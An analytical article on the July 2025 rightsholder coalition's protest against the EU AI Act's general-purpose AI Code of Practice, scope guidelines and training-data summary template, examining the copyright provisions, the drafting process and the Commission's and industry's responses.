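# The July 2025 rightsholder protest against the EU's AI Code of Practice and training-data template

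## The AI Act's copyright duties and the organisations that protested

Forty organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers issued a joint statement on 30 July 2025 against three documents that the European Commission had published that month. The documents concern the duties that the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places on makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into products such as chatbots. The first document is a voluntary Code of Practice (the Code), which has a chapter on copyright. The second is a set of guidelines explaining which models and companies the duties cover. The third is a template that companies must use to publish a summary of their training data. The signatories, who called themselves a broad coalition of rightsholders (holders of copyright or a related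 right), rejected all three documents.

IFPI, the federation of the recording industry, published the text as *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). In its best-known sentence, the coalition wrote that "any claim" that the Code is a fair and workable compromise, or that summaries made with the template will reveal enough about most of the works used in training, "is simply untrue and is a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". Read strictly, "betrayal" refers to the Commission's description of its package as balanced and transparent enough, so the charge is narrower than it sounds in quotation. The independent music publishers' forum IMPF (2025), one of the signatories, made a broader charge the same day, writing that the Commission "is betraying European culture".

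The coalition asked the Commission to revisit the package and to enforce Article 53 of the Act, which contains the copyright duties, "in a meaningful way". It also asked the European Parliament and the member states, which had passed the Act together, to challenge the process the Commission had used to produce the package. The coalition did not ask for a new law. In July 2025 it considered the existing law good but thought the Commission was applying it badly.

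### What the law requires

In the EU, anyone who copies a protected work needs the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. Developers copy enormous numbers of works when they assemble training data. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large collections of material. Article 3 covers scientific research and Article 4 covers broader uses (Council of the EU, 2025).

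Article 4, called "the TDM exception" below, is the one that matters to commercial AI companies. It allows a company to copy works to which it has lawful access, without permission or payment, unless the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" such uses "in an appropriate manner" (the opt-out). Once a rightsholder has opted out, the company needs a licence. Whether the exception covers the training of generative AI at all is disputed, and the coalition has been careful not to concede that it does.

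The AI Act leaves the directive unchanged and adds two duties for every provider, the Act's term for a company or body that places a GPAI model on the EU market.

- Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. As Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* points out, the policy has to include ways of identifying opt-outs and complying with them.
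- Under Article 53(1)(d), a provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content on which it trained the model. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that it has to use the template issued by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers.

The two duties depend on each other in practice. A songwriter who has opted out usually cannot tell from a finished model whether the provider copied her songs anyway. She needs some account of the training data before she can complain, sue or offer a licence. This is why rightsholders care so much about how detailed the summary is, and why 40 federations joined the dispute over the template. The Act does not entitle her to payment or settle infringement claims, which remain matters for copyright law and the courts.

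The Act's main guidance on how much detail is "sufficient" is in recital 107. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which are not binding by themselves. Under recital 107, the summary is meant to help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account of trade secrets. For example, the recital suggests that a provider list its main datasets and describe its other sources in narrative form.

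Rightsholders cite the summary's purpose, arguing that it can't help anyone enforce their rights if nobody can tell from it whether a provider used a given work. The Commission and the AI companies point to the limit on technical detail, since a work-by-work inventory looks like the kind of detail that lawmakers declined to require. The joint statement repeats the purpose in slightly different words but omits the limit.

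### Which documents bind, and from when

The Commission received the final Code on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including rightsholders. A provider can sign the Code to show that it complies with the Act, or show compliance by other means. The guidelines followed on 18 July and, as Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) explains, they are not mandatory either. But the template, which the AI Office published on 24 July, is mandatory, as the title of WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* states. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it has signed the Code.

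No company has to sign the Code, but the coalition fought hard over it and explained why in a letter to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, reproduced in CEPIC's *Coalition's Mail EU Ambassador and Deputy Permanent Representative*. The coalition accepted that the Code does not change the law. It feared, however, that an AI company could cite the Code in a lawsuit as a guide to what the law means, and that the companies that signed it would in effect be setting their own standard of compliance.

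The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days after the joint statement. Under the timetable that the Commission published in July 2025, the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. Mishcon de Reya read the 2027 date as a compliance deadline too, giving providers until then to bring existing models into line.

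This timetable was awkward for the coalition. It was complaining of "ongoing, wholesale unlicensed use" of its members' works, but the models in use in the summer of 2025 had two years to comply.

### Who signed

The list under the statement has 40 names. CEATL, the literary translators' council and one of the signatories, also counted "40 federations" in *40 federations of the European cultural and creative sector express their dissatisfaction* (2025). Several work across more than one field, so the grouping below, by main activity, is rough.

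| Field | Number | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Film, television and voice | 11 | Producers, video publishers, directors, screenwriters, actors, voice artists, anti-piracy groups |
| Music | 9 | Record companies, music publishers, songwriters, musicians, featured artists, managers, societies that license recordings of songs |
| News and magazines | 7 | Newspaper and magazine publishers, news agencies, journalists' unions |
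| Books and scholarly publishing | 4 | Writers, literary translators, book and journal publishers |
| Visual arts | 4 | Illustrators, comic artists, visual artists' societies, picture agencies |
| Several fields at once | 5 | Authors' and performers' collecting societies, reproduction rights organisations, entertainment unions |

The organisations report large memberships, but adding the figures together would probably count some people more than once. The same composer may well belong to a European authors' body, a worldwide one and a songwriters' alliance, all of which signed.

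The European Grouping of Societies of Authors and Composers (GESAC) coordinated the statement, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Founded in 1990, GESAC represents 32 collecting societies, which license works and collect payment on behalf of many authors. The societies, including SACEM in France and SGAE in Spain, operate in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. GESAC says they administer the rights of more than 1.2 million authors, composers and writers, as well as those of music publishers.

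Licensing is these societies' business, which shapes what GESAC wants from the AI Act. In its annual report, GESAC describes a functioning licensing market as a key requirement of compliance by GPAI providers. An opt-out that companies respect and a summary that shows what they copied would each give its members leverage in negotiations.

Many of the other signatories normally negotiate against each other. Journalists' unions signed alongside newspaper publishers, and actors' unions alongside film producers. GESAC campaigns against buy-out contracts, under which authors sign away their future royalties, and complains in the same annual report that producers are putting "big pressure" on the Commission not to legislate against such contracts. The coalition agrees that AI companies should not use works without permission, but the joint statement does not address how authors, publishers and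 producers would divide the money from licences.

To support their case, the signatories also write that the "cultural and creative sectors and copyright intensive industries" contribute nearly 7% of EU GDP and employ nearly 17 million people. They cite no source for either number and do not list the industries they counted. "Copyright intensive industries" could include much besides culture, and it is unclear whether the total includes software companies, for instance. The figures are best taken as the coalition's own, and as covering a wider group than the people the 40 organisations represent.

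### From the second draft to the joint statement

The protest had been building for most of a year. In October 2024, Euronews (2024) reported on an open letter in which creators' and rightsholders' organisations, including GESAC, called for "meaningful implementation" of the new Act. The experts then published three drafts of the Code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025), and the complaints grew sharper with each draft.

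On 27 January 2025 a group of organisations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about the second draft of the code. Kroet counted 15 signatories in *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says*, but the copy in IMPALA's *Coalition of rightholder organisations share serious concerns about the 2nd draft* (2025) lists 16. GESAC was the only one that mainly represented authors; the others represented publishers, producers, record companies and picture agencies. Their leading example was a clause on lawful access. The copyright directive makes lawful access a condition of the text and data mining (TDM) exception, but the draft required only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to meet that condition.

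By 28 March the group had more than doubled to 39 signatories, now including journalists, actors, musicians, writers, translators and illustrators. Its statement on the third draft, published by European Visual Artists as *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), was much blunter: "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." According to *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan* (Meyer, 2025), the Commission replied that the Code was a compromise and that it would judge the final version.

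All 39 organisations signed again in July, and the European Music Managers Alliance was the only new signatory. Whatever the drafters changed between March and July did not persuade any of the 39 to drop their objections.

The undated letter to the ambassadors was written in the months between. It has 37 signatories and is softer in tone. The coalition proposed that the Commission take the copyright section out of the Code for the time being, let the rest go ahead by August, and use the extra time to negotiate a text that both sides could support. The final Code kept its copyright chapter. The coalition also asked for a separate consultation with rightsholders on the actual draft of the template.

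Some governments were receptive. Italy, Portugal and Spain put copyright and transparency under the AI Act on the agenda of the ministers' meeting of 12 and 13 May, according to the Council of the EU's *The value of the Culture and creative sectors* (2025).

The coalition then took its case to the public. According to EVA, the organisations behind the March statement set up a task force, and on 20 May 2025 they launched a campaign called "Stay True to the Act, Stay True to Culture". Rettighedsalliancen's *The Danish EU Presidency should ensure that the EU AI Act provides* (2025) names GESAC and IFPI among the founders. The film and television authors' body SAA (2025) lists three requests:

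- Creators should keep control of how others use their work, and receive payment for that use.
- AI systems that use creative work should be transparent and comply with existing copyright rules.
- The EU should foster an environment in which AI and the creative market can both thrive.

These are more slogans than drafting proposals, and few people would object to the last one. The coalition made its technical demands in its letters to officials instead.

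The launch coincided with a meeting at the European Parliament. Publishers Weekly names the MEPs Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara as hosts, while GESAC names Axel Voss and Benifei. Anne-Sylvie Bameule of the French publisher Actes Sud told the meeting that the "fake AI transparency" then on offer would let AI companies keep stealing books with impunity. Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who is president of CISAC, the worldwide confederation of authors' societies, spoke for creators. He was more conciliatory than Bameule, saying the aim had to be "a win-win for creators and the tech industry". GESAC also arranged for him and three other authors to meet the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and the culture commissioner, Glenn Micallef.

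Over the summer, musicians took over the public side of the campaign. IFPI's *European artists unite in powerful video campaign* (2025), published on 7 August, reports that more than 30 artists, including the Spanish singer Alejandro Sanz, recorded messages asking the Commission to hold AI companies to account for their use of copyrighted material. Rodrigues, in *Portuguese artists launch European movement for more regulation of artificial Intelligence*, reports that 17 of the artists were Portuguese, so the group was less evenly spread across Europe than the publicity suggests. One of the Portuguese artists, Pedro Abrunhosa, said in his video that he did not authorise anyone to train generative AI on his music.

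GESAC also kept lobbying in person, bringing Ulvaeus to a meeting with Virkkunen on 23 July to press the creators' objections to the package. The Code and the guidelines were already out, and the template was due the next day. The joint statement came a week after the meeting.

The protest had no visible effect on the timetable. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* notes that the Commission and the AI Board, an advisory body of member states, endorsed the Code on 1 August. The duties took effect the following day. In September, Danish rightsholders revived the campaign for ten days ahead of a government conference on copyright and AI. They wanted Denmark, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, to press the Commission to revise both the Code and the template.

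## The rightsholders' case against the Code, the template and the guidelines

The joint statement gives almost no reasons for rejecting the package, but some of its signatories had set out their own. The most detailed account is the European Writers' Council's *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025), published on 25 July, the day after the template came out. The council represents 250,000 writers and translators in 35 countries, and it used the paper to urge the member states to improve the Code and the template or object to them. Much of the language is heated, but most of the objections are specific enough to check against the documents.

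### What the copyright chapter commits providers to

The Code's copyright chapter has five measures:

- Measure 1.1: write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it within the company. Publishing a summary of the policy is optional.
- Measure 1.2: when crawling the web, do not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and stay away from websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.
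- Measure 1.3: use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated crawlers what they may not fetch. Comply with other machine-readable opt-outs if they meet certain conditions, and publish information about the crawlers.
- Measure 1.4: build in technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce training material unlawfully, and forbid infringing uses in the terms of service.
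- Measure 1.5: give rightsholders a contact point and act on their complaints about breaches of the chapter.

The chapter also states that following it is not the same as complying with copyright law. A gap in the Code therefore does not permit copying, though the coalition feared that AI companies would argue in court that it does.

### The objections to the Code

The European Writers' Council objects that the Code requires developers to exclude pirate websites only if the sites operate on a "commercial scale", so that all the others "seem to be 'permitted'". This accurately describes what the Code's signatories have promised, but it overstates what the law allows, because the text and data mining (TDM) exception requires lawful access whatever the Code says.

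The requirement that pirate sites be officially recognised may matter even more. Rights Alliance's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025), from a Swedish rightsholders' group outside the coalition, pointed out that AI companies could scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one. The group thought this could open up practically all books, films and music, because there are so many sites and court cases are so slow. The final Code kept the condition, so a new pirate site stays outside the commitment until someone in Europe wins a ruling against it.

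Measures 1.2 and 1.3 also apply only to web crawling, and companies can get data in other ways. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, gives the example of LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books that Meta used to train Llama 3. It cites the NGO Open Future's view that the third draft left the downloading of pirated books outside the Code altogether.

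According to the European Writers' Council, the drafters removed a "key provision" that had required developers to assess whether third-party datasets were legal. The provision they removed was weaker than that. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whose copyright section Peukert and Castets-Renard presented in March 2025, required providers to make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. Checking the supplier's website could be enough. The draft expressly ruled out any commitment to check individual works.

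The writers' description fits the earlier drafts better than the final Code. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that those drafts proposed "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets. The drafters first reduced this to a question about robots.txt, then dropped the question. The final Code says only that copyright law still applies to material that third parties have scraped.

Rightsholders' other main grievance is about opt-outs. The copyright directive lets them reserve their rights in any "appropriate manner", but robots.txt is the only protocol the Code names. The European Writers' Council complains that the Code does not clearly cover opt-outs written for human readers or included in contracts. Relying on robots.txt is also a practical problem because whoever runs a website controls the file, so a composer cannot edit the one on a video platform that hosts her songs.

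Other machine-readable opt-outs could solve this, such as a reservation in each recording's metadata. The Code requires providers to comply with such protocols, but only once a standards organisation has adopted them, or once they are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in EU-level talks that include AI providers. Until a protocol meets either condition, robots.txt is the only opt-out that Code signatories have definitely promised to obey.

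Providers also do not have to confirm to an author that they have respected her opt-out. They must publish how their crawlers handle opt-outs in general and offer automatic notice of changes. A novelist can therefore find out that a company says its crawler follows robots.txt, but not whether it followed the file on her own site.

The council's more basic legal objection is that, by tying the opt-out rules to the TDM exception, the drafters give the impression that training generative AI is a kind of text and data mining, a view the council considers "most doubtful". The Code mentions text and data mining and model training side by side without equating them, and leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts. Still, a reader could easily get the impression the council describes.

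Their complaint about a grace period is less persuasive, because the AI Office had no power to enforce the duties against anyone before August 2026. The paper says that companies that sign the Code are safe from penalties until then even if they fail to follow it, while those that don't sign are exposed.

### What improved after March

The drafters made most of the chapter firmer between the third draft and the final text.

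| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate sites | "Reasonable efforts" to avoid officially recognised sites that have no substantial legitimate uses | Avoid officially recognised sites that infringe persistently and repeatedly |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to comply with qualifying protocols | Comply with qualifying protocols |
| Information about crawlers | "Reasonable measures", for example publication | Publish it and offer automatic notice of changes |
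| Third-party datasets | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
| Infringing outputs | "Reasonable efforts" to limit memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Technical safeguards to prevent infringing reproduction |
| Complaints | Accept them, with no stated duty to resolve them | Act on them diligently and within a reasonable time |

The European Writers' Council acknowledges some of this, writing that the Code is stricter than the earlier drafts because "binding commitments" have replaced "reasonable" or "best efforts". It also welcomes the measure on infringing outputs. Monika Pfundmeier, one of its vice-presidents, called that measure "a clear attack on the AI industry's success concept", though she doubted that the five biggest companies would comply. The council's praise was a concession, because in March it had joined the journalists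 and literary translators in condemning the third draft as "toxic", as the European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025) records.

The final text also addresses some of the coalition's criticisms. *Joint statement on the third draft*, the coalition's March statement as republished by the scholarly publishers' association STM, objected to "reasonable efforts" and called the complaints procedure an "empty gesture" because providers had no duty to resolve complaints. The drafters changed both. They made no concessions on the short list of pirate sites or on robots.txt, and on third-party datasets they moved further from the coalition's position. The coalition's claim in July that its feedback had been "largely ignored" is fair on those three points but understates the other changes.

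### What the template asks for

Most of the signatories' objections to the template concern how much detail a provider has to publish, which depends on where the data came from. The table lists the main requirements of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A "modality" is a type of material, such as text, images, audio or video.

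| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Its own web crawling | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, a description of the sites, and the top 10% of domains by size of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower |
| Free public datasets | The name of each dataset that exceeds 3% of all the public datasets used in a modality, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the others |
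| Datasets licensed by rightsholders | Yes or no, and the modality |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and a general description of the others |
| Users of its own services | A general description of the services, and the modality |
| Other sources, such as print that it has digitised itself | A description in prose |

Providers must also state the total amount of data, but only within broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of another.

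The template does not require a list of works, which the European Writers' Council considers its decisive flaw. The council's secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, said the template therefore "actively prevents the enforcement of rights for individual works". "Actively prevents" is an exaggeration, since authors had even less information before the template existed. But a novelist will rarely learn from the summary whether a company used her book. A company that bought and scanned printed copies, for instance, could describe them in a sentence or two without naming any titles.

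The writers had some official support for wanting a list. France's advisory council on literary and artistic property, CSPLA (2024), argued in a report for the culture ministry that the Act "does not exclude the listing of protected content" and that transparency could go as far as requiring one. At most, this shows that the Commission could have asked for a list, not that the law obliged it to.

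The European Federation of Journalists, another signatory, criticises the 10% limit in *AI* (2025) and says that companies can get around their obligations "by invoking trade secrets". The second charge is imprecise, since the template has no general provision allowing a company to leave a required field blank on trade-secret grounds. Trade secrets mattered earlier, when the Commission decided how little to ask about licensed and private data. The federation also quotes Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association DJV, who said the AI Office was "giving authors stones instead of bread".

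### What a composer would learn

Suppose that a large AI company and a small one scrape the same 2,000,000 domains. The large company has to list the top 10%, or 200,000 domains. The small one has to list the top 5% (100,000) or 1,000, whichever is lower, so it lists only 1,000. A composer has recordings on her own website, which ranks 300,000th by size in both companies' data. She also has songs on a video platform that ranks among the top 1,000 for both.

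The composer's site appears on neither list. It ranks 300,000th among the large company's domains, so the company would have to publish the top 15% to include it. She can't tell from the lists whether her site was scraped, because a site that no one scraped would also be missing. The summaries name the crawlers, so she could search for them in her website's access logs, if she has kept any. She could also ask the companies. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted domain and used protected content from it for training, but they don't have to answer.

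Both lists identify the video platform only by its domain name. The composer learns that both companies trained on something from the platform, but not whether they used her songs, because the template does not require the addresses of individual pages or videos. The entry gives her a reason to ask questions or consult a lawyer, but it isn't evidence that anyone copied her music. If the large company owned the platform, it might instead report the videos as user data and describe the service only in general terms.

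The result changes again if the companies did not crawl her site themselves. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, which counts as a public dataset under the template. A company does not have to include domains it obtained only through Common Crawl on its domain list, however large they are. It would name and link to the archive if the archive was above the 3% threshold. The composer could then look for her site there, which might tell her more than the domain list would. But if the company had used only part of the archive, it would only have to explain generally how it chose that part.

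The 10% rule has some merit. It ranks domains by size, so the listed ones probably account for much more than a tenth of the scraped content. But a summary could identify the websites behind most of a company's scraped data and still leave most rightsholders unable to tell whether their works were in it. In that sense, the coalition's complaint about "the majority of copyright works" is correct.

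### The guidelines

The coalition rejected the guidelines along with the other two documents but gave no separate reason. The European Writers' Council does not discuss them in its paper, and neither IMPF nor the European Federation of Journalists offers a specific objection to them.

Rightsholders could reasonably have objected that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) would lead to fewer training-data summaries, though the three signatories did not make this argument. The guidelines explain when a model counts as general-purpose, and so which providers must have a copyright policy and a summary. Freshfields notes that the final version raised the indicative threshold for training compute tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23 arithmetic operations, so fewer models are presumed to qualify. Models for narrow tasks such as transcribing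 speech are excluded even above the threshold.

### The complaint about access to the drafting

The signatories also criticised how the Commission produced the package. The European Writers' Council took part in all four of the Code's working groups, and its political affairs commissioner, the novelist Nina George, called the procedure "a pseudo-democratic illusion". She claimed that AI providers had regular informal discussions of their own and that they received the final draft before the member states did.

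There is good evidence that model providers had separate discussions. Drawing on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers, Corporate Europe Observatory described dedicated workshops where providers met the working group chairs. Fifteen US companies were reportedly invited, nearly half of all invitees. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

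Two officers of the European Writers' Council gave interviews for the investigation, according to its *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), so the council is not an independent source on these events. But the drafters confirm that the workshops took place. The introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "provider workshops" as a way of giving feedback, alongside the survey and the working groups.

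The Commission denied any favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that everyone had an equal chance to contribute "through the same channels" (quoted in Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with workshops that were open only to providers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission did so while giving providers direct access. Google had complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers.

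The evidence for early access to the final draft is weaker. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that leading US companies had "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, which gives the claim some weight, but the article cites no source for it. Several members of the European Parliament complained in a letter to the Commission that most providers had "reportedly" received the full text, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes (quoted in Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

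The two campaign groups also questioned the independence of the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. In June, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman. Corporate Europe Observatory had found that the consultancy Wavestone worked with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and that large technology companies were paying members of the think tank CEPS. The consultants mostly organised meetings and handled communications, but sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but thought they could be a problem for democratic reasons.

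It is harder to establish whether unequal access changed the copyright chapter. Google and Microsoft had objected in their lobbying papers to due diligence on third-party datasets, and the drafters weakened that duty in March and dropped it in July. The sequence fits the rightsholders' account but does not prove it, and other parts of the chapter moved against the technology companies. Andrews reports that when the final Code appeared, the technology industry association CCIA complained in a press release that the provisions on opt-outs and copyright complaints had got worse.

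## The Commission's reasons and the AI industry's objections

The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to the joint statement. The Music Business Worldwide article *Creative industries slam EU AI Act implementation as 'betrayal'* covered the coalition's complaints and the positions of Meta and Google, but included no response from the Commission.

The Commission came closest to answering the coalition in a letter of 27 October 2025 to the French National Assembly, which had sent it an opinion on AI and culture. In the letter, the European Commission (2025) called the text and data mining exceptions a balanced framework and praised the template as a clear and uniform way to give an overview of training data. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, who signed the letter, did not mention the coalition or address its specific complaints.

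The Commission gave its fullest defence in the explanatory notice that came with the template, six days before the joint statement. By then the Commission knew what rightsholders wanted. In slides from January 2025, the AI Office (2025) listed "work-by-work disclosure" of training data among the requests from rightsholders and NGOs, who had also asked that companies not use trade secrets to withhold essential information.

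### Why the template does not list works

The Commission's main argument rests on the word "summary" in Article 53(1)(d). It reasons that if providers had to identify the specific works they used, they would be publishing more than a summary and exceeding recital 107's limit on technical detail. This is a strong argument against requiring a full inventory of works, but a weaker one for the 10% cut-off for domains. A list of every domain would still leave out the individual pages, files and works, so it could also count as a summary. The notice does not explain why the Commission chose 10% rather than, for example, 30%.

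The second argument is about trade secrets. The Commission had to weigh rightsholders' interests against providers' interest in keeping their data sources and methods confidential. It says it asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights "in a meaningful manner". Providers therefore don't have to reveal the exact mix of their data. The Commission asks for more detail about free public datasets because the information is public anyway, and for very little about licensed data because the rightsholders concerned are parties to the licences. It presents the list of top domains as a compromise between disclosure and secrecy.

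The reasoning about licences applies better to companies that own rights than to the people who made the works. A record label knows what it has licensed, but its musicians may not. *Commission states that GPAI models trained without respecting rights reservations*, by AEPO-ARTIS, an association of performers' collecting societies, describes agreements between the US divisions of the major labels and the AI music services Suno and Udio. Musicians did not know how much the labels had received or whether the labels would give them a share. A summary made with the template would show them only that the provider had licensed some audio.

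The rule on other private datasets is harder to defend. A songwriter can look for her work in a public dataset, but she can't search a collection that a data broker sold privately, and the provider usually has to describe it only in general terms. The test is whether the dataset is publicly known, so a provider doesn't have to show that naming it would do commercial harm. In Scottish Legal News' *The EU's AI training data template*, Irish lawyers read the rule more narrowly, as permission to withhold commercially sensitive information.

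The Commission's third argument concerns enforcement. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, request corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a provider used a particular work. The Commission leaves that to rightsholders and encourages them to use mediation and the remedies under copyright enforcement law.

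This division of labour makes sense only if the summaries give rightsholders enough information to start with. The European Commission claims in its *General FAQ* on the template that the summaries will help rightsholders assess "to what extent" a provider met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. That seems optimistic, since the summaries' only information on opt-outs is the providers' own descriptions of what they did.

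### Asking about an unlisted website

The Commission recommended that providers answer questions about unlisted domains to help rightsholders whose websites are too small for the published list. Only the person who asks gets the answer, so in principle the provider doesn't have to reveal its full list of sources to competitors.

The mechanism is weak because it is voluntary, with no deadline for answering and no penalty for refusing. The companies that rightsholders most need to hear from, those that ignored an opt-out, are the least likely to answer, because a reply would give the composer evidence to use against them. A company that never scraped her website loses little by telling her so.

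Even if every provider cooperated, the mechanism would cover only part of the problem. It applies to works that rightsholders "have made available on specific internet domains", which does not obviously include pirated copies on someone else's site. It leaves out printed books that a company scanned and datasets it bought. Rightsholders would also have to approach each provider separately.

The Commission points out that rightsholders keep their other remedies, and cites Article 8 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. Under that article a court can order the disclosure of information, but only in infringement proceedings. A novelist would first need good enough grounds to bring a case, and the coalition says those grounds are very hard to find. Because answering requests is voluntary, most of the complaint remains unresolved. A binding duty to answer would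 resolve a good part of it, at least for works on rightsholders' own websites.

### What the Commission offered in 2026

The Commission restated its position in July 2026 in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, responding to Parliament's view that the existing law was insufficient. Parts of the document were evidently written some months earlier, since they refer to June 2026 as a future date. The Commission again defended the template as "clear and uniform" and recommended that providers answer requests about specific domains, without reporting whether any of them did so. It was slightly more modest about the benefits, repeating that rightsholders would be better able to assess what types of content a provider had used, but not the FAQ's claim about checking whether the mining was lawful.

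The Commission also promised to explore whether "complementary mechanisms" were needed to help rightsholders obtain the information required to license their works and enforce their rights, and whether measures were needed to make licensing easier. It also promised to investigate how to strengthen rightsholders' position when AI companies misuse their works.

The Commission had already written much the same promise on licensing to the French National Assembly nine months before. The promise on information was a bigger step. In July 2025 the Commission had presented the template as the result of a "careful balancing exercise" that gave rightsholders the relevant information, but a year later it accepted that they might need more. It committed only to exploring the need for a mechanism, however, and set no date. It did not agree to the coalition's request to revisit the package, and repeated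 from the original notice that it would review the template "where necessary".

The Commission has been much closer to the rightsholders on the legal force of opt-outs. In February 2026 Virkkunen answered a written question from members of the European Parliament about French collecting societies that had opted out on behalf of their members. According to AEPO-ARTIS, she replied that once a society has validly reserved its members' rights, companies need permission to mine the works for AI training, wherever in the world the training takes place. The association concluded that models trained in breach of an opt-out "cannot be deployed" in the EU. That conclusion goes further than the passages it quotes from her answer, which concern the duty to get permission.

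### The technology companies' objections

CCIA, whose members include some of the leading AI developers, thought the Code was too demanding for providers. In its press statement *AI Act* (2025), CCIA complained that the copyright section had got worse, and its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, objected to new measures as disproportionate and "outside the Act's remit".

The first objection concerned complaint handling. CCIA has a point about the wording of the law, because Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright compliance policy and does not mention complaints. However, a company that objects to the procedure does not have to sign the Code. Rightsholders had pressed for a stronger procedure, so CCIA was likely to object to any change that satisfied them.

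The second was a provision on companies, such as Google, that run both a search engine and AI models. The Code asks them to make sure that opting out of AI training does not make a website harder to find in search results. Without this safeguard, a newspaper that depends on search traffic might not dare to opt out. CCIA did not explain why it considered the provision disproportionate.

De Champris's third example was the process for agreeing on new kinds of opt-out, which he called vague. His criticism has held up, since a year later the Commission was still running the process and had not announced a result. Rightsholders dislike the same provision because a new protocol may depend on AI providers agreeing to it.

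CCIA also complained that signing the Code would put companies at a disadvantage against non-signatories. The European Commission said signatories would benefit, because it would focus on whether they kept to the Code, giving them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The two positions are compatible, since a company could take on extra commitments and still have an easier time with the regulator.

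CCIA had also tried to influence the training-data summary. In January 2025 it published its own template, which CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025) describes as "concise". Companies would disclose the types of data they used, such as podcasts or books, and the main sources, such as large public datasets or the scraping of public websites. They would also explain how they selected and used the data. CCIA's announcement does not mention naming crawlers or listing scraped domains, both of which the Commission later required.

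The first of the eight principles behind CCIA's template was that transparency "may not compromise" trade secrets. This is stricter than recital 107, under which the summary need only take "due account" of them. Rightsholders wanted trade secrets to give way whenever the information was essential. The Commission's template falls between the two positions but is far from the list of works that rightsholders had requested.

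### Which companies signed

Most of the best-known Western developers signed the Code, but few said much about copyright. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, published the day after the Code, contains no objection to the copyright chapter. The company did ask the EU to consider how its rules affect the supply of AI's "raw materials, including energy and training data", which suggests that it wants copyright law to take that supply into account. Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign, citing safety and transparency without mentioning copyright.

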